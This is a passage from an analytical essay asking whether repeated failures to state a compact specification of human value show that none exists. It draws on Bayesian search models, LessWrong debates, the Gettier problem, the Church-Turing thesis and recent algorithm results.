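Haldane's version also assumes that if some compact specifications work, every share of failures is equally likely, so that on average half of all compact specifications would work. That assumption doesn't suit this subject, because nobody in this debate expects half to work. If the thesis is false, it is probably because a few unusual goals work among an enormous number that don't.

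Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general formula that allows for this. A number α sets how common failures are if the universal claim is false, and the expected share of specifications that fail is then α/(α + 1). Observing n failures multiplies the odds of the universal claim by n/α + 1. If α is 1,000, about one specification in a thousand works if the claim is false, and twenty failures multiply the odds by only 1.02, which raises a probability of 50% to 50.5%. The change is small because we would expect twenty failures whether or not the claim is true.

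### An enormous number of simple goals

The cryptographer Wei Dai made much the same objection without formulas in a 2011 LessWrong discussion. Another participant had argued that even an AI that only makes cheeseburgers needs detailed knowledge of people, since otherwise it might kill a neighbor's dog for the meat. Dai suggested a utility function that penalizes anything consequential, except a cheeseburger, crossing a geographical boundary. He added that failing to think of a simple utility function for a task is only weak evidence that none exists, because an enormous number of utility functions are simple enough to write by hand.

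The boundary idea has gaps, since "consequential" needs a definition and the rule doesn't protect a dog that lives inside the boundary. But it shows how people can overlook a kind of solution. The other participant was thinking about what the machine would need to know about people, while Dai was thinking about how to keep its effects away from them. Dai was discussing particular tasks, but the point applies at least as well to goals for the whole future, where people have had even less chance to try different approaches.

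The number of possible programs doesn't settle the question, however, because people don't pick programs at random. Someone who has lost their keys looks in coat pockets and on the kitchen table rather than checking every cubic centimeter of the house, and after ten minutes without success they can reasonably start to suspect that the keys are at the office. How strongly the failed search supports that suspicion depends on how likely it was to find the keys if they were in the house.

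### A model of a skilled search

Let p be the probability, before any search, that there is a compact specification that people could find. Let q be the probability that a single attempt would find it if it exists. After n independent failures, the probability that it exists is

p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p]

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a compact specification exists and, if it does, each attempt has a 5% chance of finding it. If a specification exists, the probability that fifty independent attempts all miss it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. Fifty failures therefore lower the probability that it exists from 50% to about 7%.

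Suppose instead that the fifty proposals are variations on a few ideas and amount to only five independent attempts. The probability that all five fail even though a specification exists is then 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and the probability that one exists falls only to about 44%. Someone who counted the proposals as fifty independent failures would be much more confident that no specification exists than the evidence allowed.

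This table shows the probability that a specification exists after different numbers of failures, always starting from 50%:

| Independent attempts | 5% chance per attempt | 1% chance per attempt | 0.1% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| 50 | 7% | 38% | 49% |
| 500 | almost 0% | less than 1% | 38% |

The right-hand column represents Dai's worry. If each attempt has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a compact specification when there is one, even five hundred failures leave a 38% probability that one exists.

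People who agree about every refutation can also disagree about the thesis because they started with different levels of confidence. Suppose fifty independent attempts have failed, and each had a 5% chance of success if a compact specification exists. Someone who was 90% sure that one exists would still give it 41%, while someone who started at 10% would end below 1%.

The model also assumes that critics would recognize a good specification. If they would wrongly reject half of the good ones, the chance of success per attempt falls to 2.5%, and after fifty failures the probability that a compact specification exists is about 22% instead of 7%. Such mistakes are plausible, because the critics in the LessWrong game rejected the cheesecake goal with an argument that didn't work.

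The philosopher Toby Ord thinks critics have been too quick to reject hedonism. In the comments on *Fake Utility Functions*, he distinguishes what people aim at from what makes their lives go better. Someone with a brain malfunction might sincerely aim to lose their happiness, knowledge and friends, but succeeding would still be bad for them. So showing that people want more than happiness doesn't show that anything else is good for them. Yudkowsky replied that he considers it an important moral decision not to rewire his brain for an illusion of scientific discovery, and asked why he should listen to someone who says that only happiness is good for him.

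Ord had doubts about hedonism and said he would have strong reservations about giving an AI the goal of happiness. He only denied that anyone had refuted hedonism. His objection limits how confident the failures of other proposals can make us that value has no compact specification. Suppose someone thinks hedonism has a 10% chance of being right and that, if it is right, there is a 50% chance that pleasure has a compact definition people could find. They should give at least a 5% chance to a compact specification of value, however many other proposals have failed.

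### How thorough the search has been

The proposals for AI resemble one another too closely to count as dozens of independent attempts. Those based on smiles, pleasure, complexity and compression would all have a machine increase the amount of one thing. Once a critic has shown how one of these goals fails, the failure of the next should not be very surprising. Testing the thirteen theories that Muehlhauser and Helm left for their readers would add less variety than testing thirteen unrelated theories, because seven are versions of utilitarianism or consequentialism.

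Many of the proposers also weren't trying very hard, if Yudkowsky is right about them. He writes in *Fake Utility Functions* that "Friendly AI is an extremely tough problem so people solve it extremely fast". He says the people who brought him simple utility functions didn't know the problem was difficult and weren't looking for objections to their own ideas. He partly blames himself for calling an AI's basic goal a "supergoal", which some people took as an invitation to imagine the greatest goal ever.

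If the proposers were careless, that may explain why their proposals were bad, but it also makes the failures weaker evidence that human value has no compact specification. A careless search could easily miss one that exists. A critic therefore can't reasonably call the proposers careless and also treat their failures as the result of a thorough search.

Moral philosophers have searched more carefully. Some defenders of the thesis think it is more credible because many clever people have looked for simple answers and found none good enough. Philosophers had reason to look, since a single principle that explained all of ethics would make its discoverer famous. One participant in the 2011 discussion with Dai pointed out that a great many utilitarians had worked for sixty years without producing a theory precise enough to program. They had no formal criteria for recognizing a pleasure or a pain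 in the physical world, and no clear way to compare worlds of infinite size.

Dai answered that until recently utilitarians had little motivation to produce such a theory, that philosophers had only just noticed some of the problems, and that brain science might help with others, such as identifying pleasure. This seems right about the programming, but an ethicist who wants a principle that survives every counterexample is doing much of the same work. The record of moral philosophy is therefore fairly good evidence against a short principle that people could state in familiar words, but much weaker evidence against a rule in mathematical terms that no ethicist has had reason to use.

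As a rough guess, suppose the proposals for AI amount to five independent attempts with a 5% chance of success each, and moral philosophy adds thirty with a 1% chance each. Together, their failures would lower a probability of 50% to about 36%. Only generous guesses about the number of attempts or their chances of success would lower it below 10%.

Physicists face a similar problem with theories they can't yet test. The philosopher Richard Dawid defends a "no alternatives argument", which treats scientists' failure to find a rival theory as evidence that few rivals exist. But as *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) acknowledges, scientists may also have failed because they weren't diligent or clever enough. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) concludes that the argument isn't convincing unless other arguments support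 it, since there may be alternatives that nobody has conceived. One such supporting argument could come from how similar searches turned out in the past.

### When the failures share a cause

Similar failures are a poor sample, but if we find their cause, we can predict failures in other cases that share it. Suppose twenty phones of the same model catch fire. We can infer little about phones in general from the fires alone. But if an engineer traces them to a fault in the battery, she can predict trouble in every phone that uses the same battery, including models she has never examined, though she still knows nothing about phones with a different battery.

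De Morgan made a similar point about Laplace's rule. He called its probabilities minima because they apply to someone who knows only how the observed cases turned out. A person who already has good reason to believe that uniform laws govern a subject can learn as much from one new case as others learn from many.

A shared cause of failure also means that a large number of proposals need not include a correct one. Yudkowsky made this point in a reply to a reader, using a comparison with proofs that God exists. People have offered a great many, and he thought it quite likely that all of them are mistaken. If God doesn't exist, every proof fails for that reason, and thinking of more doesn't help. In the same way, if value is too complex for any short goal, a thousand short goals will all fail.

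The comparison shows that many proposals can all be wrong, but not that these ones are wrong for a shared reason. A religious person could agree that every known proof fails and still believe in God. To support the thesis, a critic has to identify the shared reason and give independent evidence for it.

The best candidate explanation for these failures is that the things people value are not derived from one another, as Yudkowsky argues in *Fake Utility Functions* with his example of a mother's love for her daughter. If he is right, and if a powerful machine wouldn't produce one of these goods as a means to another, a machine whose goal includes only some of them will leave out the rest.

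Frankena's list of goods has eighteen headings. Choosing some of them and leaving out at least one gives 2¹⁸ − 2, or 262,142, possible shorter lists, far more than anyone could test one at a time. But a critic who showed that each of the eighteen goods is independent of all the others would show that every shorter list omits something valuable.

Independence is hard to establish by comparing goods in pairs, as critics often do. They might argue, for example, that a machine with the goal of happiness would have no reason to promote freedom. But two goals together might produce a third good that neither would produce alone. A machine that only had to make people happy could replace their friendships with drugs, and one that only had to leave them free might let them be lonely. A machine that had to keep existing people happy and let them refuse the drugs might have to leave their friendships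 alone. Goertzel hoped that choice would protect many other goods in this way.

A better test would give the machine every good except one as a goal and check whether it still leaves out the missing one. Yudkowsky imagines such cases in *Value is Fragile*, where each mind lacks only boredom, contact with reality or conscious experience. These three cases are stronger evidence that the goods are independent of one another than any refutation of a one-word goal, but three is a small sample.

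Even if the omission objection succeeded completely, it would show only that a good list has many items. A program could tell eighteen items apart using a few bits for each, so almost all of its length would come from defining them. Arbital's article therefore adds that many of Frankena's goods don't seem to have short definitions. The omission objection provides no evidence for this claim, because a critic can see that friendship is missing from a goal without knowing how many bits it would take to define friendship.

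### Short lists and short rules

A more serious limit is that a long list can come from a short rule. Suppose someone tries to specify the prime numbers by listing 2, 3 and 5. A critic points out that 7 is missing. The proposer adds 7, and the critic names 11. Every finite list leaves out some primes, and multiplying the listed numbers together never produces a missing one, because no prime is the product of other primes. Yet a few lines of code can specify all of them by checking whether a number greater than 1 has any divisor besides 1 and itself.

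The critic is right about every list and about the shared cause, but would still be wrong to conclude that the primes have no compact specification. The argument about value has the same gap. The goods on Frankena's list might be independent, in the sense that none is a means to another, even if some short rule picks out all of them. In Arbital's article, Yudkowsky defines the complexity of value as the claim that value consists of many independent facts and that these facts don't come from "a single computationally simple rule". Failed lists can support the claim of independence, but they are not evidence about whether such a rule exists.

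In the same article, Yudkowsky says that good reasoning about facts does have such a rule at its core, which is to prefer simpler hypotheses and those that match the evidence. He uses this to explain why natural selection shaped people to answer questions such as where to find fruit, which snakes are poisonous and who is plotting against them, yet their descendants could work out general relativity, which no hunter-gatherer had needed. He thinks value has no such core. But if someone had tried to specify good reasoning with a list such as "find fruit and avoid snakes", a critic could have kept naming missing skills, just as critics do with value, so the omissions alone wouldn't have shown whether there was a core.

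A reader of *Value is Fragile* thought that human values might be the details of some simpler aim, and compared them to the utility function of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to the reader, that function had 8,000 parts, but someone who lost all of them could build a new set from the single aim of winning at chess.

Another reader answered that the comparison fails if one cares about the parts themselves. If Deep Blue had emotions, and took joy in each of its 8,000 parts whether or not it won the game, then winning would be its programmers' goal and not its own. The reply shows that a short rule for value is adequate only if a machine that maximized it would produce the things we value. Explaining where those values came from, as reproduction partly explains parental love, isn't enough.

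Such a rule could be short and still produce a varied world. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a LessWrong post from January 2010, makes this distinction in its title. A critic who describes how varied a good future would be has described an outcome, but still has to show that no simple goal leads to it.

Yudkowsky allows for one kind of short rule. A caveat to the thesis on Arbital describes a simple computer, with perhaps a hundred internal states, that finds human value by running the whole history of evolution again and again. It would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species until it found one similar to humanity. Yudkowsky excludes this program because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and because the simulated beings could suffer and die in vast numbers. That is a reasonable restriction on a thesis about what people could actually build.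 But he doesn't argue that the program is impossible or identify any human value that it omits.

Critics have tested only a few rules that were supposed to generate many goods. The clearest case is Schmidhuber's rule, which was meant to produce science, art and jokes from progress in compression, without listing any of them. The goal of increasing complexity is similar, and so is growth, which Goertzel expected to produce reflection and selves. Under any of these rules, a machine may find something worthless and easy to produce that scores higher than the intended goods. Yudkowsky's example for compression is encryption devices.

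Perhaps every short rule has a maximum like this, which is easy to achieve and worthless, because a short rule can't contain enough information to exclude them all. Rules would then share a cause of failure, as lists do, and the inductive step would be complete. But three or four failed rules are too few to establish this, and it doesn't follow from the independence of human goods, so a critic would need an argument about short rules in general.

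## How often failed definitions have meant that no short definition exists

Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have all failed for decades to find a short answer to some question, and in several cases we now know whether one existed. We can't use these cases to estimate how often failure means that no short answer exists, because there are too few of them and people mostly remember the searches that ended in a surprise. But they can show whether a search looks different when there is nothing to find, and we can then compare the search for a definition of human value with them.

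### Knowledge

Muehlhauser and Helm recall that each new definition of knowledge has met a new counterexample, and they suggest that ethics is stuck on a similar "moral theory merry-go-round". They borrowed the image from the philosopher Brian Weatherson's *What Good are Counterexamples?* (2003), but that paper argues that a simple definition might survive its counterexamples.

Under this definition, knowledge is justified true belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* explains that the three conditions are supposed to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient. For example, you know that a train leaves at noon if you believe it does, you have good evidence such as a timetable, and it really does leave at noon.

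Edmund Gettier attacked this definition in a three-page paper in 1963. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and by chance he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good evidence for it, but hardly anyone would say that he knows it.

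Many philosophers tried to repair the definition with a fourth condition. An obvious one is that the belief must not rest on a falsehood, such as Smith's belief that Jones would get the job. Alvin Goldman's 1976 barn example challenges this condition. Henry is driving through a district where, unknown to him, nearly all the barns are just painted fronts. He happens to look at the only real one and believes it is a barn. His belief doesn't rest on a falsehood, yet many philosophers deny that he knows.

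Robert Nozick proposed that people who know something would not have believed it if it had been false. This gives the expected answer that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, since a painted front would have fooled him. Saul Kripke then supposed that the real barn is red and none of the painted fronts are. Henry wouldn't have believed there was a red barn if there hadn't been one, so Nozick's condition implies that he knows he is looking at a red barn but doesn't know he is looking at a barn. In Robert Shope's 1983 survey of this literature, Weatherson finds dozens of interesting definitions that philosophers had dropped because of a single case.

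The repairs seem to have failed for the same reason. Turri's *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* describes Linda Zagzebski's recipe for making counterexamples. It starts with a belief that has enough evidence behind it, adds bad luck that would normally make the belief false, and then adds good luck that makes it true anyway. Zagzebski argued that the recipe works against any definition of knowledge as true belief plus some other condition, if a false belief can also meet that condition. A critic can take such a false belief and change the story so that it comes out true by luck. This argument covers definitions that nobody has proposed yet, as the inductive step requires, but not a definition whose extra condition guarantees truth.

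Timothy Williamson concluded in 2000 that knowledge has no analysis of the traditional kind. As Weatherson reports the argument, no definition can divide knowledge into independent parts, one about the person's mind and one about the world outside it. But Williamson also gave a short description of knowledge, as the most general factive mental state. A factive state is one that people can be in only if what they have in mind is true. For example, nobody can see that it is raining unless it is raining. Williamson had ruled out only one way of specifying knowledge, which is to build it from simpler parts. His description wouldn't help a programmer much, though, because "mental state" would still need a definition.

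### Keeping a simple theory despite its counterexamples

Most philosophers think Gettier refuted the old definition, though according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) a small but growing number disagree with the usual view of his cases. Weatherson thinks it possible, "although perhaps not likely", that we should keep the definition and reject the intuition about Smith.

Weatherson begins with ordinary mistakes about words, such as people once saying that whales were fish and that the sun was not a star. They were wrong, even though everyone around them used the words the same way, because most of the things they called fish share something important that whales lack. Weatherson thinks a definition should agree with most of our intuitions, avoid unacceptable consequences, use theoretically important terms and be simple. Defining knowledge as justified true belief does badly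 on intuition but may do better than its rivals on the other criteria. He also notes that philosophers already treat ethics this way. Few of them think an unpleasant case immediately refutes utilitarianism, although they accept one good counterexample as enough to refute a theory of knowledge.

Weatherson thinks the repairs failed because no reasonably simple property closely fits the way people use the word "knows". He therefore accepts inferring from repeated failure that no short definition matches people's verdicts, but he questions whether a definition has to match them.

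A hedonist can use the same defense. Pleasure is a simple candidate for what makes things good, and most things people value in ordinary life please somebody. Weatherson allows that a counterexample counts for less if it is far-fetched or if we can explain why people find it convincing. A universe of endless bliss is far-fetched, and status quo bias explains some of the refusals to enter Nozick's experience machine. So hedonism could be true even though nearly everyone who considers that universe recoils from it.

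Weatherson himself limits this defense. He says a theory can reform our intuitions but can't overturn nearly all of them, and that strong intuitions count for more than weak ones. He also reports Peter Klein's objection that Gettier's cases reveal that justified true belief was never a simple property. Some justified beliefs are true because of what justifies them and others are true by coincidence, so the label may cover two different things. Similarly, if contentment and beatitude differ as much as Frankena thought, "pleasure" may be a label for several things, and hedonism would lose the simplicity that was the reason for keeping it.

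A mistake about value also has higher stakes than a mistake about knowledge. If we wrongly decide that Smith knows who will get the job, we misuse a word and can correct ourselves later. But programmers can't correct their mistake if they wrongly decide that only pleasure matters and build a machine that accepts no further advice.

### Games and fruit

The kind of counterexample gives another clue. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nothing is common to all games. If someone says that games are competitions, a critic can point to patience, a card game played alone, which lacks the proposed feature. Gettier's cases have all the proposed features of knowledge but still aren't knowledge. Weatherson, following William Ramsey, argues that a concept held together only by overlapping similarities should produce counterexamples of the first kind. Nearly all the counterexamples about knowledge are of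 the second kind, so he concludes that knowledge isn't such a concept.

The omission objection resembles the objection about games. The critic names something people value, such as a friendship or an unwelcome truth, that lacks the proposed feature. By Ramsey's test, value is less likely than knowledge to have a short definition.

But the test can mislead when people have searched only among familiar features. In 1975 the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis chose six categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles, and twenty members of each. They gave people ninety seconds to write down the attributes of a member such as an olive or an orange. In four of the categories only one attribute applied to all twenty members, and in the other two none did. For fruit, the shared attribute was that you eat it, which doesn't distinguish fruit from other food such as bread. Rosch and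 Mervis concluded that resemblance to typical members holds these categories together.

Weatherson answers that the dictionary defines "fruit" perfectly well, as the edible product of a plant, consisting of the seed and its envelope. The definition even explains why olives and tomatoes count as fruit, a fact that surprises many people. The experiment measured only how many features come to mind in a minute and a half. Philosophers have spent far longer on value, but they too have mostly looked among features that people readily name.

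### Moral principles

Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, think the search for principles of right action was a mistake. Their main reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that principles have exceptions and the exceptions often have exceptions. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) gives an example. Breaking a promise seems wrong, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. A more cautious form of the view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, allows that some principles may be true but holds that they are "at best crutches" and that good moral judgment doesn't depend on them.

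Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue against particularism from how people learn the word "right". Everyone learns it from a finite number of cases and then applies it to new ones, often in agreement with other people. If right acts had nothing in common that we could describe without moral words, the old cases would be no guide to the new ones. They conclude that there must be a pattern, whether or not anyone can state it.

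A particularist could answer that people follow the pattern only because they share certain feelings and concerns, and that someone without these would see no pattern. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu examines a related argument from the same three philosophers and finds in it no compelling objection to the idea that right acts have no common shape.

Even if the reply succeeds, the pattern may still be long. Suppose a child hears a verdict of right or wrong on 100,000 acts while growing up. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so together they carry at most 100,000 bits, about five pages of plain text. But the verdicts, like labelled photographs of smiles, fit an enormous number of patterns, and children need inborn preferences to settle on similar ones. A complete specification for a machine would have to include those preferences, and nobody knows how many bits they would take.

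Ethics is also a poor precedent for the inductive step, because philosophers still disagree about whether a short, complete theory of right action exists. Such a theory would come close to being the compact specification that the complexity-of-value thesis rules out.

### Calculation

Logicians had more success defining calculation. In the early 1930s they had an informal idea of a function that a person could calculate by following fixed rules, without ingenuity, but they had no definition of it. One natural approach starts with simple operations, such as adding one, and builds new functions by repeating old ones a number of times set in advance. Multiplication, for instance, is repeated addition. But in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann had described a function that anyone can calculate by rules but that grows too fast for this method to produce. The method therefore left something out, as critics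 say simple goals do.

A more general argument seemed to threaten any replacement. Suppose a definition lets us list all the calculable functions as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. We can then define a new function:

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

To calculate g(7), we take the seventh function on the list, apply it to 7 and add one. These are fixed rules, so g is calculable. But g differs from f₇ at 7, from f₈ at 8, and so on, so it isn't on the list. If someone adds g, the critic can do the same with the longer list.

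Alonzo Church nevertheless proposed that the calculable functions are those definable in his λ-calculus, a notation for building functions out of other functions. According to lecture notes from a computability course at the University of Helsinki, Church wrote in a letter of November 1935 that Kurt Gödel had called the idea "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church's student Stephen Kleene tried the trick with g and found that it no longer worked, because it assumes that every procedure on the list always finishes. Some procedures in the λ-calculus run forever without giving an answer. If the seventh procedure does so when applied to 7, then g(7) has no value, and g need not differ from the seventh procedure. No general method can remove such procedures from the list.

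Church published his definition in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* explains that he stated it in terms of recursive functions probably because of Gödel's doubts. He had proved these functions equivalent to the λ-definable ones. Alan Turing independently reached a definition based on an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. The claim that these definitions capture the informal notion is now called the Church-Turing thesis (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997).

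All these definitions pick out the same functions, so the proposal that Gödel rejected was already correct. He doubted Church's grounds for the definition but never named a calculable function that it left out, and he accepted the idea after seeing Turing's analysis. An expert's rejection of a compact proposal is therefore weak evidence when the expert has no counterexample. The history also shows that even when a critic has found a real omission and has a convincing general argument, there can still be a short definition to which neither applies.

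### Long searches for algorithms

People who study algorithms ask whether a procedure with a certain speed exists, not whether a concept has a short definition, so their record is useful here only as evidence about long searches. That evidence is unusually clear because proofs settle the questions, and several of those proofs appeared in the autumn of 2026.

One search was for a fast way to find the cheapest set of connections that links every point in a network, such as cables between towns. Computer scientists call this set a minimum spanning tree. They wanted an algorithm that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best known algorithm without random choices took time n × α(n), where n is the size of the network and α is the inverse of Ackermann's function. Ackermann's function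 grows so quickly that α stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. Removing this factor was a major open problem for decades, and Aaronson's wife Dana spent about two years on it. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which removes it. They credit an AI model with the main ideas.

Researchers had good reasons to keep looking for a solution to this problem, because the failed attempts had come close and an algorithm that made random choices already reached the target. Someone who only counted the failures would have missed these reasons and become steadily more pessimistic.

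The search for the fastest way to multiply square matrices, which are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns, ended differently. The textbook method takes about n³ steps. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and that others had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, but they had no proof. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) said opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be". In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can do better.

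In the decades before that proof, researchers failed to reach an exponent of 2, which was impossible, and failed to get from 2.371 down to 2.25, which was possible all along. Before 2026, nobody could have told from the record of attempts which of the two was impossible. The true exponent, 9/4, is not the 2 that some people had hoped for, but it is still a simple number. Similarly, the failure of pleasure as a goal would not rule out a goal that is only a little less simple.

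One result falls between the two kinds of proof and resembles the critics' position. Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that arguments like the one behind the October method can't produce an exponent below 9/4. Maier notes that this limit applied only to that kind of argument, and that the question about other algorithms stayed open until the November proof. Similarly, a critic who shows that every short list of goods omits something has not ruled out a short rule.

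Researchers have sometimes treated a long failure almost as a proof of impossibility. In 1999, for example, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential-time hypothesis. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the solver has to find out whether any yes-or-no settings of n variables satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis says that for some fixed c greater than zero, every method needs about 2^(cn) steps. Other researchers used it to derive many claims about which problems are hard. According to Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential.

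In November, within a month after one expected impossibility was refuted, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved another that researchers had long expected, Leslie Valiant's conjecture that no small arithmetic circuit can compute a quantity called the permanent. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP, a famous related conjecture, from 97% to 95% after the refutation and raised it to 96% after the proof.

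### Where human value fits

The search for a definition of human value has some features in common with the searches that succeeded, but more with the search for a definition of knowledge. One difference is that repairs ended the counterexamples only in the successful searches. Logicians widened their account of calculation, and in the ninety years since, nobody has found a calculable function that it leaves out. Philosophers added one condition after another to their definition of knowledge, and the counterexamples kept coming. Goertzel's proposal fared more like the philosophers' definitions. He added growth to happiness, then choice, and an early reader still pointed out that preservation was missing.

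Agreement between separate proposals is another sign of success. Church and Turing started from different ideas and arrived at the same set of functions. Compact goals for an AI don't agree in this way, since a machine that maximized pleasure, one that maximized compression and one that maximized growth would build very different worlds. These goals therefore lack one of the best reasons logicians had for accepting Church's and Turing's definitions, though this doesn't prove that all the goals are wrong.

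It is also harder to tell when a proposal about value has failed. Computer scientists have proofs, and logicians could agree that g follows fixed rules. Most philosophers agree about Smith and his coins. People disagree much more about life in an experience machine, and critics can only imagine the universes they are judging. Their rejection of a goal is therefore less reliable evidence of failure than a Gettier case, and people could more easily reject a good specification, as Gödel rejected Church's definition.

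Finally, human habits affect the meaning of "knows", but not how fast an algorithm can run or which functions a set of rules can calculate. Habits that formed case by case needn't fit a short rule. English plurals mostly follow one rule, but a complete account also has to list exceptions such as "mice", "children" and "sheep". Unless the hedonists are right, what is good for people also depends on what they happen to care about, so value may need a long list too. But "fruit" is also a human category, and it has a short definition because the things people call fruit develop from similar parts of plants. Counting failed proposals can't show whether the things people value have a comparable common origin, because that depends on how human desires arose.

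## Reasons for the thesis that do not depend on failed proposals

Evidence for the complexity-of-value thesis comes from the evolutionary origin of human desires and from what neuroscientists have learned about how brains assign value. Yudkowsky's main reason doesn't depend on any facts about people. He thinks short descriptions are so rare that we should expect human value not to have one. None of this support depends on the failure of particular proposals, such as building an AI to make people smile, so it might justify the claim that every compact specification fails, even though a run of failures can't.

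### Most strings have no short description

In Arbital's article on complexity of value, Yudkowsky argues that most 1,000-byte strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so even a clever person could not find one. He calls this the core reason to expect that attempts to reduce value to a simple principle will fail.

The fact is easy to prove by counting. A byte is eight bits, so a 1,000-byte string has 8,000 bits, and there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different strings of that length. To shorten one of them to 990 bytes or less, someone has to find a program of at most 7,920 bits that prints it. There are two programs one bit long, four programs two bits long, and so on, which makes

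2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2⁷⁹²⁰ = 2⁷⁹²¹ − 2

programs altogether. Each prints at most one string. The share of 1,000-byte strings that anyone could shorten by ten bytes or more is therefore less than

2⁷⁹²¹ / 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ = 1 / 2⁷⁹

or about one in 6 × 10²³. Arbital gives the share as fewer than 1 in 1024, which is true but very loose. Since 1024 is 2¹⁰, that figure is the limit for strings that a program can shorten by more than ten bits, not ten bytes. For a principle of value that fits into ten bytes, the limit is 1 in 2⁷⁹¹⁹.

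The proof is about strings chosen at random, but most of the strings people deal with aren't random. English uses some letters and words far more often than others, so an ordinary compression program will usually shorten 1,000 bytes of a novel by hundreds of bytes, which would practically never happen with 1,000 random bytes.

Yudkowsky uses 1,000 bytes as an illustrative length for an exact specification of worthwhile happiness. If that is the length of the shortest possible specification, then by definition nobody can shorten it, and the counting adds nothing. If it is the length of a specification that somebody has written out, that specification may be as compressible as the novel. Also, 1,000 bytes is only about thirty lines of code, so someone who accepted that figure for all of human value would be close to denying that value is complex.

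A critic could count goals instead of strings, which fits the thesis better because a goal only has to produce an acceptable future. There are fewer than 2⁸¹ goals of at most 80 bits. Suppose each would lead a machine to produce one particular future, and only one possible future in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is acceptable. If the futures these goals produced were a random sample, the chance that any of them was acceptable would be less than 2⁸¹/2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 2⁹¹⁹. But they wouldn't be, because short goals tend to produce futures with a strong pattern, such as one where all the available matter has become diamond. We would still need to know whether any acceptable future has a pattern that a short goal could pick out.

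### The antiprediction

Both counts assume that human values resemble a random draw. Wei Dai questioned this in *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, the 2011 LessWrong post that started the discussion about machines that make cheeseburgers. One participant defended the assumption by calling the complexity of value an "antiprediction".

*Antiprediction*, by Nesov, Yudkowsky and colleagues, defines an antiprediction as a confident statement that sounds startling but is close to what someone would believe if they spread their probability as evenly as possible. Suppose we know only that a process takes between a nanosecond and a century, and we have no idea which power of ten is right. That range covers about eighteen and a half powers of ten. The range from one year to three years covers less than half of one, so the probability that the process takes one to three years is under 3%. We can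 therefore say that it almost certainly won't take one to three years, which sounds like expert knowledge even though we know almost nothing about the process.

The conclusion depends on which possibilities we treat as equally likely. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* describes a television interview with an Australian who put his chance of winning a new lottery at fifty-fifty, because "either I win or I don't." He should have given equal probability to every combination of balls. The participant in Dai's discussion argued that giving equal probability to "value is simple" and "value is complex" is a similar mistake, because only a few of the many possible sets of values are simple. The participant compared expecting a simple summary of the human brain to expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and form a regular grid. The brain would have one of the few simple sets of values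 only if it had a clean design controlled by a simple goal, and it is full of accidental complexity.

Another participant asked why simplicity should count as rare. Much of mathematics is simple, so a defender of the antiprediction first has to show that minds are among the things that usually aren't simple. We know that every combination of lottery balls is equally likely because engineers built the machine that way, and we know nothing comparable about values. A regular grid of molecules would be astonishing in air but is ordinary in ice, because different processes arrange the molecules.

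In *‘Simplicity bias’ in science*, the Oxford physicist Ard Louis describes a tendency, in biology as well as in engineering, for simple outputs to be much more likely than complex ones. He begins with monkeys hitting typewriter keys at random. Suppose the monkeys type bits instead, and a 200-bit program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s. They have a 1 in 2²⁰⁰ chance of typing the program, compared with a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of typing the million digits directly. Random changes to instructions therefore produce patterned results far more often than random changes to the results themselves.

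Genes are more like instructions than a finished list of desires, which weakens the assumption that human values are a random draw. It doesn't show that those values are simple. Human bodies also develop from genes, and they have plenty of repetition and symmetry, but nobody knows of a short description of them.

Whether we should expect value to be simple also depends on what value is. In a comment on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Toby Ord says that if value depends on the characteristics of humans, it can inherit their complexity, and Occam's razor is no objection. He thinks a simple theory of value fits naturally with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In a large survey at the time, 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism, and 27.7% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. Another commenter noted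 that the split was closer among specialists in the subject, at 42.5% to 38.2%. Ord also said that most of the realists favored a form of realism very different from the one Yudkowsky criticizes, so the survey doesn't show that most philosophers expect value to be simple.

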